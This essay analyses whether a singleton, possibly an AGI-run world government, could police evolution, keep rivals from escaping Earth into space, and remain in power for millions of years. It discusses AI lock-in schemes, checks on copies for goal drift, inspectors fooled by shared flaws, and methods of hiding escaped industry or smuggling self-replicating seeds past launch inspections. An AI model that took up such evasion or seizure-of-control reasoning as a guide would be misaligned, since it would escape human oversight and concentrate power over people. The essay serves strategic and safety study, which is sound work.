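The comparison is also discouraging because bodies became good at policing through natural selection, as those that were bad at it left fewer offspring over a great many generations. There is only one singleton, so selection among singletons can't improve its policing. The policing would have to work by design, and the singleton might not survive its first serious mistake.

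However, a designer can do things that evolution cannot. It can read a program's instructions, test a new safeguard in one isolated city, and change every machine as soon as it finds a weakness. It can also keep several independent inspectors, so that an agent that deceived one would still have to deceive the others. The lack of evolutionary trial and error is a serious handicap, but it doesn't mean a singleton would have to get everything right in advance.

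### Selection inside the ruler

Selection could also occur among the inspectors meant to prevent it. If a singleton consists of many offices or AI copies, those that seek larger budgets may get them and use them to gain still more. Over time, the government could fill up with the parts that were best at expanding, even if all of them had started with the same instructions.

Bostrom recognizes that a stable singleton would have to regulate its internal affairs to prevent such challenges. One of his suggestions is a safety pact, in which an upload gives trusted agents, before it changes itself, the power to undo the change if they think its earlier self would not have approved. One of these agents might be a copy of the upload. A singleton could make similar arrangements for its offices, and could stop them from deciding their own budgets or choosing their own successors.

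This would work best for changes whose effects show up quickly. An overseer might not understand a much more capable version of itself, and a subtle change in that version's goals could look harmless until long after the period for reversing it had ended. Comparing each copy with a protected original would catch altered instructions but not reveal whether the original instructions were good. A singleton's own goals might also drift over long periods, but that is a separate problem.

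A more basic objection is that no ruler can ever stop competing. lumpenspace (2026) argues in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* that selection favors agents that value intelligence and keep improving it over those with fixed, narrow goals. On this view, a singleton would still face that pressure after defeating every rival, because it would have to notice unexpected developments, repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. All of this takes intelligence, so even keeping the world unchanged would be demanding.

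The last point is right, but it doesn't show that selection would still be acting on the singleton. A ruler may need to be clever to survive even if no competitor exists to replace it when it is less clever than it could be. It needs enough intelligence to handle its subjects and the natural world, and it can limit how intelligent its subjects become. Selection also doesn't always favor more intelligence. As a commenter on lumpenspace's post observes, ants are enormously successful, and a world where copying is fast and takes few resources might favor huge numbers of simple agents over a few brilliant ones.

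lumpenspace acknowledges that lock-in is the strongest objection to the argument, and that a singleton which fixed a narrow goal before selection could act would count against it. The dispute is then about whether a ruler could remain competent without changing what it wants. It would have to keep learning, because diseases and pests would go on evolving under any government and some problems would be new. If it failed badly enough to split into independent parts, there would again be several groups, and selection among them would resume.

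### What stopping evolution could mean

The most literal way to stop evolution is to eliminate variation. A singleton could come very close to this with machines that don't need to learn, by encrypting their blueprints and making exact copies. For a whole society, though, it would have to make everyone alike in every respect that affected reproduction, and keep them that way. Preventing new types would not be enough if several already existed, since the type that reproduced fastest would still spread.

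Another way to stop evolution is to stop reproduction. Yudkowsky points out that cumulative selection requires much of the population to be replaced repeatedly. If nanomachines ate the Earth and ran out of material, they might not complete another generation before the Sun died. A singleton could achieve something similar less destructively by repairing its existing agents and allowing no new ones. It would also have to limit the growth of firms and other organizations, which can spread without new agents. Even then, ideas could pass between minds, and some would spread faster than others.

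Bostrom recommends steering reproduction, which leaves variation and reproduction in place but controls which types gain from them. Populations still change, so evolution in the ordinary sense continues, but the singleton decides which changes can spread widely. It can allow novelty and experiments because it can intervene if one turns out badly. To do this, it has to keep watching and act while the dangerous type is still rare enough to control.

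A singleton would probably copy its sensors and factories exactly, strictly limit the copying of uploads and AI systems, and tax firms. It could do all of this from one planet. But these methods work only on agents that the singleton can find and reach, and a group that left Earth with its own means of reproduction might escape all of them.

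## Whether a rival could escape to space and overtake a singleton on Earth

A group that escaped into space with a self-replicating factory would be free of the singleton's taxes and inspections, and could use nearly all of the Sun's energy to grow. Given enough time, it could overtake Earth. A singleton could guard against this by settling space first. It could also stay on Earth and stop anyone else from leaving, which might be enough if it took power early and monitored launches closely.

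### The argument for staying on Earth

The argument that a singleton need not settle space has four steps:

1. Selection can act on the singleton itself only if there are other powers that are independent and growing.
2. When the singleton takes over, everyone able to found such a power is on Earth or depends on it.
3. The singleton can stop whatever tries to leave afterwards, or pursue it before it becomes dangerous.
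4. So the singleton does not need to settle space to prevent rivals.

If we ignore aliens, the first step follows from the Price equation, in which selection between groups requires at least two groups. The step is slightly too narrow as a guide to security, because even a base that never grew could be dangerous if it could push an asteroid toward Earth. A singleton would therefore have to watch small colonies too, but only a colony that grew could permanently surpass it.

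The second step is true today. The only people living off Earth are the crews of the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station, and they would soon run out of food without cargo ships. No machine in space can build a copy of itself.

A singleton would be much less certain to stop or catch everything that left later, and it would need hardware in space to try. That hardware would not amount to expansion as long as Earth built and replaced it, and neither would a fuel plant on the Moon that relied on spare parts from Earth. A garrison on Mars that made its own ships would count as expansion, and the singleton would then have to worry about the garrison becoming a rival.

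### What an escaped industry could grow into

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A rival in space could in principle collect much of the rest with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If it captured 1 percent of the Sun's output, it would have about 22 million times as much power as all the sunlight that falls on Earth.

A singleton could not match this from the ground. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts and Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use could double only 13 times before it required all of that sunlight. Fusion could supply more, but the extra heat would warm the planet, as it would with Freitas's replicators.

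In the Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson considers what he calls the Grabbing New Resources Argument, which says that a country could use a temporary lead to take the solar system's unclaimed resources and end up with more than 99.9 percent of all resources. He isn't sure a leader could take so much more than its share. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw that letting it take everything would put them at its mercy. It might get more if being first was a large advantage, or if it could credibly promise to respect the others' sovereignty.

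His earlier point, that claiming space could make a temporary lead permanent, holds even if every country takes only its share. A leader with 90 percent of world output could claim 90 percent of the solar system before the others caught up.

This is a good reason for a leading country to hurry into space, since it fears that its followers will catch up. It applies less well to a singleton, which has no independent followers and can stop its subjects from becoming independent however good their technology gets. A singleton would need the resources of space for its own security only if someone else might take them.

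Some people who study space governance think that a race for the Sun's energy could be decisive by itself. One of them divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages, first for Earth, then for the solar system and finally for the galaxy. On this argument, a small head start in the second stage becomes a very large lead because most of the growth comes late. In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 plan for building a Dyson swarm out of Mercury, 99 percent of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year mining project. In the three-stage model, the first builder has about five times its follower's energy after about 36 years, and could then use lasers or missiles to destroy the follower's swarm.

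The same argument includes the claim that 0.1 percent of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. That figure looks wrong whether Earth's energy means the sunlight that reaches it or the power humanity uses. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about 2.2 million times the first and about 19 billion times the second. The argument still holds, because even the smaller ratio would be overwhelming.

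The three-stage model's author guesses that competition on Earth will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future, competition in the solar system about 30 percent, and competition in the galaxy almost none. Davidson replied that Earth seemed to have room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that someone would gain a decisive advantage before going to space. If so, competition in the solar system would matter little. Energy use on Earth can grow by only about four more orders of magnitude, but that may be plenty, and output can grow faster than energy use.

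None of these numbers comes from data, and the model describes a race between powers that are all free to build. Its author says that space governance matters most if nobody has already won on Earth. Once a singleton rules the planet, a rival needs more than a head start of a few years. It must first escape and then survive while it is still small.

### How much warning Earth would have

An escaped industry might start with one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. It would have to double a little over 27 times to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 174 million gigawatts. The table shows how long that would take, and how long it would take to match humanity's present energy use and to capture the Sun's whole output. These calculations don't come from a published source.

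| Doubling time | Humanity's present use (14 doublings) | All sunlight reaching Earth (27 doublings) | The whole Sun (58 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1 month | 14 months | 2.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 year | 14 years | 27 years | 58 years |

The singleton would have to notice the colony and reach it within this time. With present rockets, a trip to Mars takes about seven months. Suppose the colony had 1 gigawatt of power when the interceptors launched. If its power doubled every year, it would have about 1.5 gigawatts when they arrived. If it doubled every month, it would have 128 gigawatts, which is less than 1 percent of the power humanity uses today. If it doubled every week, it would have more power than Earth receives from the Sun before the interceptors arrived.

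A singleton that relied on pursuit would therefore be fairly safe against a rival with a doubling time of a month or more, but at serious risk if the doubling time were a week or less. Faster interceptors would help, but they would still need to find the rival and get through its defenses.

The supply of energy doesn't rule out the fast cases. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a square meter of collector that turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity produces about 270 watts. In about four days it would gather 100 megajoules, the energy that Freitas allows for making a kilogram of product. If each square meter of collector and its share of the factory weighed a kilogram, the energy supply would allow a doubling time of a few days. Mining, refining and moving material between asteroids would probably make the doubling time much longer, but nobody knows by how much because no such industry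 has been built.

Noticing the colony might be easier than reaching it. An industry has to shed all the power it uses by radiating heat. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a dark asteroid one kilometer wide absorbs about a gigawatt of sunlight and re-radiates it as infrared, so a one-gigawatt industry would be at least as bright in the infrared as that asteroid. Astronomers have already found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids that size.

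The escapees could try to hide by building next to a real asteroid, keeping thin collectors edge-on to Earth, working on the far side of the Sun or posing as an ordinary mining company. The estimate given with the three-stage model is only about a 20 percent chance that someone could hide the building of a Dyson swarm, and then not for long. A singleton would also have better instruments than today's astronomers. NASA's two STEREO spacecraft, launched in 2006, could together see the whole surface of the Sun by 2011. Telescopes in similar orbits could watch the far side of the solar system, and the singleton could build and replace them all from Earth. A fake mining company is more worrying, because the singleton would have to tell a harmless factory from a dangerous one. It could avoid the problem by not licensing any independent miners.

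If pursuit failed, the singleton could build its own industry in space and try to catch up by investing more at the start. By one estimate from the debate over Dyson swarms, a project that began with $500 million would grow about 80-fold in its first four years, so a project starting four years later would need $40 billion to match it. That might be too much for a company, but it is less than 0.05% of the world's yearly output, all of which a singleton could command. Even if the singleton could afford the equipment, manufacturing and launching that much of it might take too long.

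In this case, the singleton would have to expand. The argument for staying on Earth applies only while the policing works, so a prudent singleton might keep equipment ready for rapid expansion in case the policing failed.

### Colonies and probes that left before the takeover

If a self-sufficient colony already exists when someone takes over Earth, the new ruler could not subdue it by cutting off supplies. The ruler would have to conquer the colony or persuade it to join, and would not be a singleton until one of these succeeded. Conquest might be feasible early on, since a young colony would have a tiny fraction of Earth's industry and its people would live in thin-walled habitats surrounded by vacuum. But the colonists would see an invading fleet months before it arrived, and they might be able to retaliate by diverting an asteroid toward Earth.

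No one is close to building a self-sufficient colony in space, though some people are working toward one. *Space governance*, a post on the EA Forum, says that SpaceX is very well placed to dominate any settlement of the Moon or Mars in the near term and is firmly committed to its Mars plan. A town on Mars that could make its own computer chips and medicines is probably many decades away without much better automation.

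Machines may get there before people do. The journal paper *Self-replicating probes are imminent* describes how a self-replicating interstellar spacecraft might use material from asteroids, and reports a way to 3D print circuits for neural networks from similar material. "Imminent" is optimistic, because nobody has demonstrated such a machine on Earth. But if the paper is right, the second step of the argument could become false while all humans still live on Earth.

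Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, late 2025) discusses what a craft would need to found a rival power. Moorhouse uses Toby Ord's term "totipotent" for a system that is independent, self-sustaining, and eventually able to achieve anything humanity on Earth could. He notes that someone might gain a decisive strategic advantage on Earth before anyone else had a self-sustaining presence elsewhere that they could hide or defend. The argument for an Earthbound singleton depends on this order of events. The most likely technology for such a takeover is advanced AI, which would also make self-sustaining machinery much easier to design, so the gap between the takeover and a self-sustaining presence elsewhere could be short.

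The hardest case is a probe that has already left. Universe Today describes a "seed" probe of only 10 kilograms that carries a civilization's knowledge, and perhaps some biological material, instead of people. Its AI could rebuild the civilization at the destination. The probe would be very hard to find once its engine stopped. If it was heading for an asteroid, the singleton would have to wait for it to grow bright enough to see and then react within the times in the table. But the probe is designed as a backup, and its AI would use few local resources and limit its own copying until someone needed the backup. It would not be a rival unless its instructions changed.

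A probe bound for another star would be a slower threat. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away. At a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any present spacecraft, the probe would take more than 42 years to arrive, and any craft it built there would take as long to come back. Earth would have at least 85 years, plus the time the probe took to build an industry. Some plans for fast interstellar travel also use lasers near the Sun to speed the craft up or slow it down, and a singleton could switch those lasers off.

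Whoever took over Earth could also search the launch records for a rival's spacecraft. Humanity has sent only a few hundred craft beyond Earth's orbit, and astronomers know roughly where most of them went. The search would be far harder after a few decades of busy commercial spaceflight, which gives a would-be singleton another reason to act early.

### Secret launches and hidden cargo

About ten governments or groups of governments can reach orbit on their own rockets. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a course handout for lawyers, notes that the Outer Space Treaty already requires states to authorize and supervise what private companies do in space. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches. A singleton would inherit these rockets and rules, and could put all launches under a single permit office that, unlike today's regulators, could refuse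 everyone.

Big launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, as Moorhouse points out. A small rocket would be easier to hide. In 2018, Japan's space agency put a three-kilogram satellite into orbit with a rocket less than ten meters long, small enough to fit in a large barn. Escaping Earth takes about 1.4 times the speed needed for a low orbit, so the rocket would have to be bigger or the cargo smaller. Even so, a rebel group with good factories could probably build one in secret.

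A rival could not launch a rocket unnoticed. American satellites have detected the heat of missile launches since the 1970s, and a rocket takes about eight or nine minutes to reach orbit. Today's governments have mostly failed to build defenses that can stop a missile while it is still climbing, because they can't keep interceptors close enough to an enemy's launch sites. A singleton would have no foreign territory to keep out of, so it could station interceptors everywhere. Moorhouse leaves interception and sabotage out of his calculations, but says they could be far more effective than debris if nobody prevented them.

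Hidden cargo is a greater danger than a secret rocket. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that launches could increase from hundreds a year to hundreds a day. Three hundred a day is about 110,000 a year. If one launch in 10,000 carried a hidden seed and inspectors caught 99 percent of the seeds, one would still escape about every nine years.

Launch companies currently check payloads mainly to prevent problems during flight, and Moorhouse guesses that someone could hide a destructive device too easily. A seed could be even harder to find, because a replicator of the size Freitas considers would be far too small to see and would add no measurable weight to a satellite. But it would need a way to reach an asteroid and start work there, so the smuggler would also have to take over the satellite or send it somewhere suspicious.

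The best way to prevent smuggling is to control who has self-copying machinery. A singleton would need such controls anyway to manage selection on Earth. It could also ban everyone else's launches, build every payload itself and track each one until it burned up. The ban would be very unpopular with people who wanted to leave, but that would be a much smaller problem for the singleton than a rival in the asteroid belt. The remaining risk would come from insiders who build or inspect the payloads, so the singleton would have to watch its own staff at least as closely as its subjects.

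### Closing the sky with debris

A cruder way to stop launches is to fill the space around Earth with junk. Moorhouse examines this in detail, and although he presents his work as a rough research note, it is the most useful treatment of the question. He calculates the expected number of fatal collisions for one rocket as

*E*[*C*] = *nσvT*.

Here *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic meter, *σ* is the area the rocket exposes to them, *v* is their speed relative to the rocket, and *T* is the time the rocket spends among them. The chance of getting through unharmed is *e* to the power −*E*[*C*].

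Moorhouse considers a rocket that exposes 100 square meters and takes 500 seconds to cross the most crowded region, between 250 and 1,250 kilometers up. He uses the rate of fatal hits on satellites to estimate that the rocket would suffer about 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits per square meter per second. Multiplying this rate by the area and time gives a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of losing the rocket, or one loss in two million launches. He compares the rocket to someone running across a highway, who is much less likely to get hit than someone driving along it for days with cars coming from both directions.

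The number of fragments could rise sharply through Kessler syndrome, a cascade in which each collision creates debris that causes more collisions. Moorhouse thinks this is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion (very rapid growth in physical production) if people keep breaking the rules on disposal and nobody gets much better at avoiding or removing debris. In a severe case, with 500,000 times today's danger, there would be an average of 0.25 fatal collisions per rocket. About 78 percent of launches would still get through, so each success would take an average of 1.28 rockets.

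In the same cascade, satellites would face something like 100 fatal hits a year. The debris would destroy the satellites a singleton used to detect escapees, while barely slowing the escapees down. Rebels might therefore set off a cascade just before they left, so a singleton would need ground-based radar and telescopes that could work without satellites.

Deliberately releasing fine grains would block rockets better. If all the debris were one-millimeter grains with the density of sand, Moorhouse's formula would give about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per kilogram. An average of ten collisions per launch would take about 60,000 tonnes of grains, and people on the ground would then need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one rocket through. An average of 100 collisions would take 580,000 tonnes. (The paper gives a tenth of these weights because of an error in converting kilograms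 to tons.) All the payloads launched in 2024 weighed about 2,000 tonnes in total.

Debris from broken satellites would need 25 times the mass to cause as many collisions, even if it had all ground down to pieces between a millimeter and a centimeter across. Moorhouse estimates that stopping unshielded launches would take about a million tons of such debris. By his formula, that would cause about seven collisions per launch, and roughly one rocket in a thousand would get through.

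These amounts could be much too high or much too low. The calculation for deliberate debris counts only the 1,000 kilometers the rocket itself travels. Fragments would pass it at about 10 kilometers per second, so in 500 seconds it would meet five times as many, and a fifth of the mass might be enough. But Moorhouse also assumes every hit is fatal and all the pieces are the worst possible size. He expects the real amount to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger.

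Shielding favors the escapees. A Whipple shield has a thin outer sheet some distance in front of a thicker wall. A fragment moving at 10 kilometers per second shatters or vaporizes when it hits the sheet, and the remains spread out before reaching the wall. Moorhouse estimates that less than a centimeter of aluminum behind the sheet would stop a fragment a centimeter wide. A single solid wall would need to be 4.6 centimeters thick and would add about 75 tonnes to a rocket the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which weighs about 30 tonnes without fuel. With the outer sheet, the extra weight would be closer to 10 tonnes, and the walls of the fuel tanks could provide some of that. Large rockets have less surface per tonne carried, so they are easier to protect.

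Shields would also help more than extra launches. If each rocket would take 100 dangerous hits on average, launching more rockets is hopeless, because the number needed grows exponentially with the average number of hits. But a shield that blocked 99 percent of these hits would reduce the average to one, and more than a third of the rockets would get through. Moorhouse concludes that the rockets would probably win in the end, unless someone designs debris that can penetrate the shields without shattering.

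Debris would be an especially poor tool for a singleton. Grains of 1 to 5 millimeters fall from an altitude of 500 kilometers within days to months, so the singleton would have to keep replacing them. It could not block only chosen routes, because debris spreads around the planet and there is no single route out. The debris would also destroy the singleton's own satellites. A singleton that can send thousands of tonnes of sand into orbit without opposition already controls the launch sites, so it could stop the rockets on the ground instead.

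Moorhouse's chief worry is that someone could send out a totipotent craft first and then use debris to stop everyone else from leaving. He doubts that this makes sense either, because other countries would see thousands of tonnes of sand going up and try to stop it or launch craft of their own. Anyone strong enough to defeat them all could have taken over Earth directly, without the debris.

### Rules made before anyone leaves

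Policing would be easier if the people who might leave had agreed to the rules in advance, but today's rules settle very little. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies, but a mining company doesn't need sovereignty over an asteroid to build a factory from it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 proposed an international regime for exploiting lunar resources, but the major spacefaring states have not ratified it.

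AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a more ambitious scheme, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for *AI 2040*, explains that the countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The monitors would be well placed to spot a self-copying factory before anyone launched it. But slower AI also gives settlers more time to become self-sufficient before anyone could form a singleton.

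The team moved its ideas about space from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it worried that discussing auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes a suggestion from the supplement that every probe sent to colonize another star should carry a "nightwatchman," a superintelligence that stops the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. In Forethought's fuller proposal, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage in its colony and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would enforce its rules locally because punishment from light-years away would come too late to matter. Legitimate authorities could still update the rules after it had left, for example if everyone voted for a new prohibition.

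A colony with a nightwatchman would not be an independent rival as long as the nightwatchman stayed loyal. But the rule covers only craft that leave the solar system, so escapees who went no farther than the asteroid belt could grow on the Sun's energy without a nightwatchman. To protect a singleton on Earth, the rule would have to cover every craft able to start an industry anywhere, including on the Moon. Extending it is likely to be controversial, since Forethought would probably oppose having nightwatchmen at all without strong guarantees that they could enforce only a narrow code.

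People may also be less eager to escape if they expect a share of space anyway. The epilogue to *AI 2040* gives everyone claims to cosmic resources. One commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of it put each person's share at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and doubted that anyone on Earth would have enough money to buy many such shares. A share that large would be a strong reason to wait for permission if people trusted the promise. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that they shouldn't, because even if AI systems recognized property rights among themselves, they would have no particular interest in upholding human ones. To keep people on Earth this way, a singleton would have to start distributing actual resources fairly soon.

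Temporary rules might be easier to agree on than a permanent division of space. *How to make the future better* suggests "if… then" agreements that take effect only after a condition is met, such as an intelligence explosion or a space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. The second condition might leave little time to act, because a space economy of that size is fewer than seven doublings from matching Earth's. If Earth's economy stood still, those doublings would take more than six years at one per year, but less than seven months, about as long as the trip to Mars, at one per month. A rule triggered by the first factory off Earth that could copy itself would leave much more time.

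## How long control from one planet could last

A singleton that gained control of a planet could still lose it. The Mongol Empire, the largest connected land empire in history, split into four rival states within a century of its founding. If a government has the same chance of falling every year, that chance must be below about 1 in 1.4 million for even odds of lasting a million years, and below 1 in 1.4 billion for a billion years. No human government has come close to being that stable, so anyone who expects a singleton to last that long has to explain why it would be so much less likely to fall.

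### Why digital rulers might last

Human rulers die, and their successors, who grew up under different conditions, usually want somewhat different things. Founders try to bind their successors with constitutions and scriptures, but later generations can reinterpret these texts when the founders are no longer there to object. Regimes also fall because soldiers refuse orders, subjects revolt or foreign armies invade.

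Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove most of these causes. Digital storage can preserve a detailed description of an institution's goals without loss, and AGI systems could then run the institution and pursue those goals competently. The three think such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if it also had enough power to defend itself.

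William MacAskill explains how rulers might make their control last in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The rulers write a constitution as complicated as they like and train an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it. They either let this AGI run the country or build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings on what it means. They keep copies of the AGI in several places. Working copies change as they learn, so the rulers reload the original from time to time to check that the others still have its goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

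A government run by digital minds does not lose its rulers to old age, and it can fill a vacant post by making another copy. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploaded his mind and then staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Revolt becomes much harder when the soldiers cannot change sides. A regime that designs its future subjects can also make them loyal from the start, so it might not even need to watch for revolt. Digital minds do not remove foreign rivals, however. A singleton has none when it begins, but it has to prevent new ones from emerging.

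Redundant copies can make corruption of the stored goals extremely unlikely. Suppose the original AGI takes up 10 trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between yearly checks. At every check, machines compare the copies and set each bit to the majority value. With these made-up numbers, the errors that remain are as follows.

| Copies | Wrong bits left after each check | Wrong bits over a billion years |
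|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 30 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000013 |

Every two extra copies cut the errors roughly 300,000-fold, so losing the text of the goals is not a serious worry. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is reasonable for stray radiation if the copies are far apart, but much less reasonable for other kinds of failure.

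MacAskill also expects the world to become less disruptive. New technologies have often upset old regimes, but they would stop doing so once a civilization had discovered nearly everything there was to discover. A commenter on his summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, thought this alone would account for much of the expected stability, because social change comes largely from technological, economic and demographic change and should slow down when they do.

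A regime could build up all this protection over time. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." If each period is twice as long as the one before and the government has a 5 percent chance of losing power in each, it has a 42 percent chance of surviving 17 periods (1.3 million years) and a 25 percent chance of surviving 27 (1.3 billion years). If the risk also halves from one period to the next, the government has about a 90 percent chance of never losing power. But if the risk stays at 5 percent per decade, it has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

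MacAskill says these mechanisms are likely enough to matter, though he isn't confident that any of them will appear. Most later replies are favorable. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the arguments in his whole series "surprisingly robust." A reader of the LessWrong copy of his summary doubted that one culture could stay in control of several star systems but readily accepted that it could stay in control of one, which is all a singleton on Earth needs.

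### Why they might not

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson had already answered an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, and it consistently rots. An archived file stays the same, but a program in use has to be changed whenever its surroundings change, and each change makes the next one harder.

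In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy argues that no agency could stay unified and keep its values, even on a single planet. One of his reasons is that a value system that succeeds changes the world it was made for. Americans in the eighteenth century had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but he thinks its success has since made it ambiguous, futile or even harmful. An AI that transformed the world would outgrow its founding concepts much faster.

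Reloading the original AGI would not fully solve this problem. Suppose the constitution gives each person one vote, and a thousand years later a citizen makes a million copies of herself. The founders never decided whether each copy gets a vote. Someone would have to teach the reloaded AGI a thousand years of history before asking it to decide, and whoever chose the lessons could influence the answer. The rulers could instead write down a procedure for extending their ideas to new cases, and MacAskill explicitly includes values that contain instructions for revising them. Such a procedure might preserve something of the founders' aims for a very long time, but nobody could predict where it would lead.

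Tivy's other main argument is that a singleton would split into factions that eventually fight. A large mind or government has to divide its work among parts, and the parts develop their own interests. They also disagree about strategy, and he thinks some disagreements can only be settled by building both alternatives and seeing which works. By then, each alternative has its own resources and supporters. He also argues that states hold together mainly because they face outside enemies, which a singleton would not have. If he is right, settling space would not save the singleton, because it would create more parts that could come into conflict.

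This is a real danger, but Tivy's evidence comes from people and human institutions. No king could inspect a general's mind or replace him with a verified copy of a loyal general. Competition among a ruler's offices is a form of selection, and Bostrom and others proposed safeguards against it that have no close historical equivalent. These safeguards might fail, but we cannot estimate how often from the record of human empires.

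Tivy also appeals to mathematics. Results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself, and MIRI searched for many years for an agent design that would provably keep its goals, but did not find one that worked. This counts against any guarantee of permanent control, but less against a government that only needs to be reliable, since the same theorems apply to ordinary computers, which engineers trust to control aircraft. The difficulty is greatest for a mind that wants proof that a more intelligent successor will share its goals. A singleton could avoid this by not building such successors, but it would then be limited to the intelligence it already had.

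Identical copies also make identical mistakes. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance units ran the same software. A number too large for the program shut down the backup, then the main unit less than a tenth of a second later, and the rocket broke up shortly afterwards. Majority voting among any number of units running that software would not have helped. If a singleton's inspectors were all copies of one AGI, they could all be wrong about a new technology or vulnerable to the same deception. The singleton could use inspectors with different designs, but these would be more likely to disagree about goals, which is how Tivy's factions start.

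Even a united singleton might slowly become incompetent. *Will World Government Rot?*, also by Hanson, collects examples of systems that decay. Legal codes grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with very few firms innovate less. But whole biospheres and competitive industries keep improving, largely because they replace their failed parts. Hanson asks which group a world government would belong to, and whether a simple, modular design would be enough to prevent it from decaying.

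The examples support different conclusions. Hanson notes that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, so slower growth need not lead to death. He also cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that the risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's founding, then leveled off. A singleton without rivals could survive being slow and wasteful, but it would still have to handle epidemics, accidents and clever subjects. It could allow competition among firms and cities to keep itself capable, as long as it could stop the winners from becoming too strong.

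Defenders of lasting control have to show that the yearly risk of collapse keeps falling toward zero. Perfect storage isn't enough, since most of the remaining risk comes from misjudgments, factions and shared flaws. Critics don't have to prove Tivy's claim that a stable singleton is impossible. Even an unavoidable one-in-a-million chance of collapse each year would end half of all singletons within 700,000 years. Neither side has a good way to measure a risk that small.

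The critics' case is stronger against permanent goals than against permanent supremacy, since a singleton could reinterpret a goal such as liberty every few centuries and still be in charge. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime survives. I think it's quite plausible that a digital government could stay in power for thousands of years. The arguments on both sides about millions of years are too far from any experience to support much confidence.

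### Impacts and eruptions

A singleton that avoided internal collapse would still face natural disasters. The table uses common estimates for asteroid impacts. Its figure for the interval between super-eruptions, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material, comes from a 2018 analysis by Jonathan Rougier and colleagues. Their best estimate was 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

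| Event | Average interval | Expected number in a million years | Expected number in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption | 17,000 years | 59 | 59,000 |
| Impact of a 1-kilometer asteroid | 500,000 years | 2 | 2,000 |
| Impact of a 10-kilometer asteroid | 100 million years | 0.01 | 10 |

The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometers wide. A singleton could deal with most asteroids by finding them early and pushing them slightly off course. NASA showed in 2022 that this can work, when its DART spacecraft struck a moonlet about 150 meters wide and shortened the moonlet's orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

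To make an asteroid miss Earth, a singleton would have to shift it by roughly Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometers. With a century of warning, changing its speed by 0.2 centimeters per second would be enough. For an asteroid a kilometer wide, which weighs about a billion tonnes, this would take around 200 tonnes of spacecraft hitting it at 10 kilometers per second, or 2,000 tonnes with ten years' warning. An asteroid 10 kilometers wide weighs a thousand times more, so the singleton would probably need nuclear explosives. It could launch all of this from Earth. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to deflect because astronomers may see them only a year or two before they arrive. A singleton would have to keep interceptors ready and guard them closely, since anyone who took control of them could use them to push an asteroid toward Earth.

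Nobody knows how to prevent a super-eruption. It would cover a large region in ash and dim the sunlight for years, and harvests would fail around the world. A colony on Mars would do little to help people on Earth, who would need stored food and ways to produce more with little sunlight. People with stone tools lived through the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, so a prepared world government could presumably survive a super-eruption too. A government of machines would need power stations that didn't depend on the Sun.

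Floods of lava are rarer and last much longer. Those that formed the Siberian Traps 252 million years ago continued for hundreds of thousands of years and probably caused the worst mass extinction known. That is too long to wait out in a shelter. But on most estimates the lava released carbon more slowly than industry does now, so a singleton with a large industry might be able to remove the carbon as fast as it came out.

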